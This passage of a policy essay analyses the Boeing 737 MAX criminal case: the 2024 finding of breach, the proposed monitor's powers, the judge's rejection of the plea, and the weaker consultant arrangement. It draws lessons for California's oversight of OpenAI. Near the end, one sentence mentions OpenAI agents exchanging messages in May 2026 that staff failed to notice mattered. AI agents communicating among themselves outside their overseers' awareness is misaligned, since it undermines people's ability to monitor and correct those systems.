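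Boeing had to meet with the Justice Department's fraud section at least quarterly and report each year on its compliance program and the results of testing it, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). It also had to report promptly any evidence that its employees had defrauded a government agency or an airline. On matters under investigation, it had to hand over documents on request and try to make staff available for interviews or sworn testimony. These were strong powers, but prosecutors had nobody of their own inside Boeing to tell them what to ask for.

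### The door plug and the finding of breach

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Skift (2024) reported that Boeing had been under intense federal scrutiny ever since. The Department of Justice (2024) explained in a letter to the victims' families that prosecutors had six months from the end of the term to judge whether Boeing had complied. On May 14, they concluded that Boeing had not complied.

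Their account of the breach does not mention the door plug. It describes three problems in Boeing's factories:

- **Work done out of order.** Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 warned that this could lead it to deliver unsafe planes, but senior executives gave priority to keeping planes moving through the factories.
- **Missing records.** Boeing received numerous reports of workers breaking its rules on recording the removal of parts. Without a record, the company could not verify that anyone had put a part back properly.
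- **False stamps.** Mechanics stamp a record to confirm that they have finished a job. Boeing received hundreds of reports of improper stamping and gave staff more training, but did not test well enough whether the training worked.

Prosecutors treated these as failures to prevent fraud because Boeing relies on its factory records when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is safe to fly. They did not accuse the company of a second fraud, and they acknowledged that it had taken "considerable steps" to strengthen its compliance program, so the meetings and reports may have helped.

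Boeing never accepted the finding of breach. Both later agreements describe the account of the breach as the prosecutors' view, whereas Boeing admitted the facts of the original fraud. Judge Reed O'Connor noted that Boeing had hinted at legitimate arguments against the finding, but the case ended without a trial, so no court ruled on them.

The victims' families suspected that prosecutors had acted only because of the accident. One of their lawyers told O'Connor that the government "was forced to find" a breach after the door came off. Prosecutors would have had to decide by July 2024 anyway, and the problems they described went well beyond one plane. But the families have a point about the timing, because most of the evidence dates from years when Boeing was supposed to meet with prosecutors every quarter.

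### The monitor that prosecutors proposed

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and serve three years of probation. It also agreed to hire a monitor at its own expense.

Under the department's usual procedure, the company proposes the candidates for monitor, but prosecutors kept more control over the choice of Boeing's. They would advertise the job, pick six qualified applicants and let Boeing meet each of them. Boeing could strike one, and prosecutors would choose from the rest. The monitor had to certify that it had no interest in Boeing and would not work for the company for at least three years afterward.

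The monitor had to judge whether Boeing's fraud-prevention program worked and whether its directors and senior managers were committed to it. In particular, the monitor had to judge whether Boeing had connected the program to its safety and quality work. The monitor could not review Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, which prosecutors left to the FAA.

The first review would have gone as follows:

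1. **Work plan.** Within 60 days of starting, the monitor writes a plan of what it will do and which documents it needs. Boeing and prosecutors have 30 days to comment, and prosecutors settle any dispute.
2. **Review.** The review begins within 120 days of the monitor's appointment. The monitor reads documents, visits a sample of sites, interviews staff and tests the program. It may use Boeing's own audits if it trusts their quality.
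3. **Report.** The monitor has 150 days from the start of the review to report to Boeing's board and to prosecutors. It files a summary with the court for the public within another 30 days.
4. **Recommendations.** Boeing has 150 days to adopt them all. If it thinks one is impractical or too expensive, it must object within 60 days and propose another way to achieve the same purpose. Boeing and the monitor then have 45 days to agree.

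The monitor would then carry out at least two more reviews, each checking Boeing's progress and adding recommendations where necessary. After the third review, the monitor would certify whether the program was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect fraud. If every step took as long as the agreement allowed, the first report would arrive nine months after the monitor started and the third after about two years and four months.

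The monitor could not force Boeing to do anything. If Boeing and the monitor still disagreed about a recommendation, Boeing did not have to carry it out while prosecutors considered the matter. But prosecutors could count the refusal against Boeing when they decided whether it had kept the agreement, and they alone made that decision for most of its compliance duties.

Boeing would have found it hard to hide things from the monitor. It would have had to give the monitor access to any relevant document, site or employee the monitor reasonably requested. It could have withheld confidential legal advice, but if the monitor was not satisfied, Boeing would have had to explain to prosecutors in writing what it was withholding and why. The monitor would also have had to tell prosecutors immediately if Boeing withheld necessary information without good reason.

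If the monitor suspected that Boeing was breaking the law, it would normally tell the company's top lawyer, its compliance chief or the board's audit committee. If the suspected offense endangered public safety or involved senior managers, the monitor was supposed to report it directly to prosecutors without telling Boeing.

### Why the judge rejected the plea

The families wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive its reports, because prosecutors had been supervising Boeing since 2021 without success. Prosecutors answered that they had a "proven track record of effective oversight".

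O'Connor sided with the families in December 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024). He objected that prosecutors had promised to choose the monitor in keeping with their "commitment to diversity and inclusion", which he thought would lead them to consider race. He also objected that the agreement gave the court too small a role. He could have punished Boeing for failing to hire a monitor but not for ignoring the monitor's advice, because only the first would violate its probation. He wrote that if Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, the government's attempt to ensure compliance "has failed".

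O'Connor's objection about the court's role was reasonable, since involving the court would have made the monitor's advice harder to ignore. But his ruling left Boeing with less supervision than the plea deal he rejected would have. Fortune (2025) reported that the ruling freed Boeing to challenge the government's case and forced prosecutors to negotiate again. During the six months of talks, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and ended the diversity policies that had troubled O'Connor. By late May 2025, prosecutors had given up both the guilty plea and the charge.

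### A consultant instead

The new deal was a non-prosecution agreement, under which Boeing pays and cooperates and prosecutors do not pursue the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including the $243.6 million penalty and the $455 million of spending from the rejected plea, and $444.5 million for the families.

Boeing also agreed to hire an "independent compliance consultant", which resembles the proposed monitor in some ways. The consultant must have no continuing interest in Boeing, report to prosecutors at least twice, and tell them if Boeing withholds necessary information without good reason. Boeing and the consultant also meet prosecutors at least every three months, more often than the 2024 plea required.

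But Boeing conducts the reviews itself. The consultant helps plan them, observes Boeing's tests and recommends improvements, which Boeing may decline if it gives prosecutors its reasons. The reports are confidential, and the public does not get a summary. Prosecutors also removed danger to the public from the list of reasons for the consultant to report suspected lawbreaking directly to them. This is a strange omission in a case about two plane crashes, though it may matter little in practice because the consultant can still contact prosecutors at any time.

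Prosecutors justified the lighter arrangement by citing "meaningful improvements" at Boeing and the FAA's promise to keep its oversight at a higher level. The FAA's role is a fair reason, because its inspectors can examine factory work that the monitor would not have been allowed to review. OpenAI has no comparable regulator, so it could not use this argument against having a monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, but complained that Boeing would now fix its culture with "a consultant of its own choosing", according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. That is slightly unfair, since prosecutors can reject a candidate who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. FlightGlobal reported that he also agreed with the families that the deal did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe, but wrote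 that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with it. Refusing would have achieved little, because prosecutors had promised Boeing not to pursue the case even if he kept it open.

The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and lost in March 2026. In May the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision became final in June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing's obligations run for two years from the signing of the agreement or the hiring of the consultant, whichever was later, so they last until at least late May 2027.

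### What a monitor might have caught

Boeing's managers already knew about most of the problems prosecutors later cited. The company had written the warnings about out-of-order work and received the reports about stamps and missing records. Its compliance office, which was responsible for preventing fraud, had no part in those risk assessments and too small a part in fixing the missing records. A yearly report on the compliance program could therefore have been honest and still left out the worst factory problems.

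It is unclear how much prosecutors heard at the quarterly meetings. They learned of one important case, false stamping at Boeing's South Carolina factory, only when Boeing disclosed it in about April 2024, three months after the agreement's term had ended.

A competent monitor would probably have found the gap between the compliance office and the factories. It could have requested the internal reports, seen hundreds of complaints about stamping, and asked Boeing how it knew its training had worked. It could then have recommended a better test and checked at the next review whether Boeing had run it. Prosecutors might have known about the problem by 2022 instead of 2024.

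However, prosecutors wrote the monitor's instructions in 2024, after they had found the problems in the factories. A monitor appointed in 2021 would probably have concentrated on what Boeing's pilots told the FAA, since that was the fraud in the case, and might have spent a year on that before looking at a factory.

A monitor would have been much less likely to prevent the door plug accident. It would have visited only a sample of sites, and even under the 2024 terms it could not review manufacturing decisions. It might have warned that Boeing kept unreliable records of removed parts, which make a badly fitted panel harder to notice. But Boeing's inspectors and the FAA were responsible for finding the faulty panel.

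A monitor at OpenAI with similar instructions could have asked why a team that noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026 did not see that the exchanges mattered, and whether staff had anyone outside management to tell. If its instructions excluded engineering decisions, it could not have told OpenAI how to isolate the agents.

### Quarterly meetings with a charge behind them

Boeing met with prosecutors about as often as OpenAI must make its senior people available to Bonta. Prosecutors also received written reports each year and had firmer rights to documents and interviews than the memorandum gives Bonta. At the end of the three years, they still concluded that Boeing had failed to build the compliance program it had promised. Bonta's office should therefore not expect too much from quarterly meetings alone.

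The prosecutors also had far more leverage than Bonta has. They had already filed a criminal charge, Boeing had admitted the facts behind it, and they could declare a breach without first persuading a judge. A conviction would have threatened a large part of Boeing's business because, Legal Dive reported, the company would probably have needed waivers to keep working for the Defense Department. Bonta has filed no charge and has no confession from OpenAI, and he would have to prove any breach of the memorandum in court.

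Even so, Boeing's 2021 commitments covered less of its factory operations than prosecutors later wanted, and by 2025 the Justice Department had agreed to drop its charge in exchange for money and a consultant. A strong threat of enforcement is of limited use if officials change their minds about carrying it out.

The memorandum has no end date, which gives Bonta one advantage over the prosecutors. California could still take OpenAI to court over a meeting it refuses to hold in 2035. By contrast, if the Boeing door plug had blown out a year later, the prosecutors would probably have dismissed the charge already, and the 2021 agreement would have been over.
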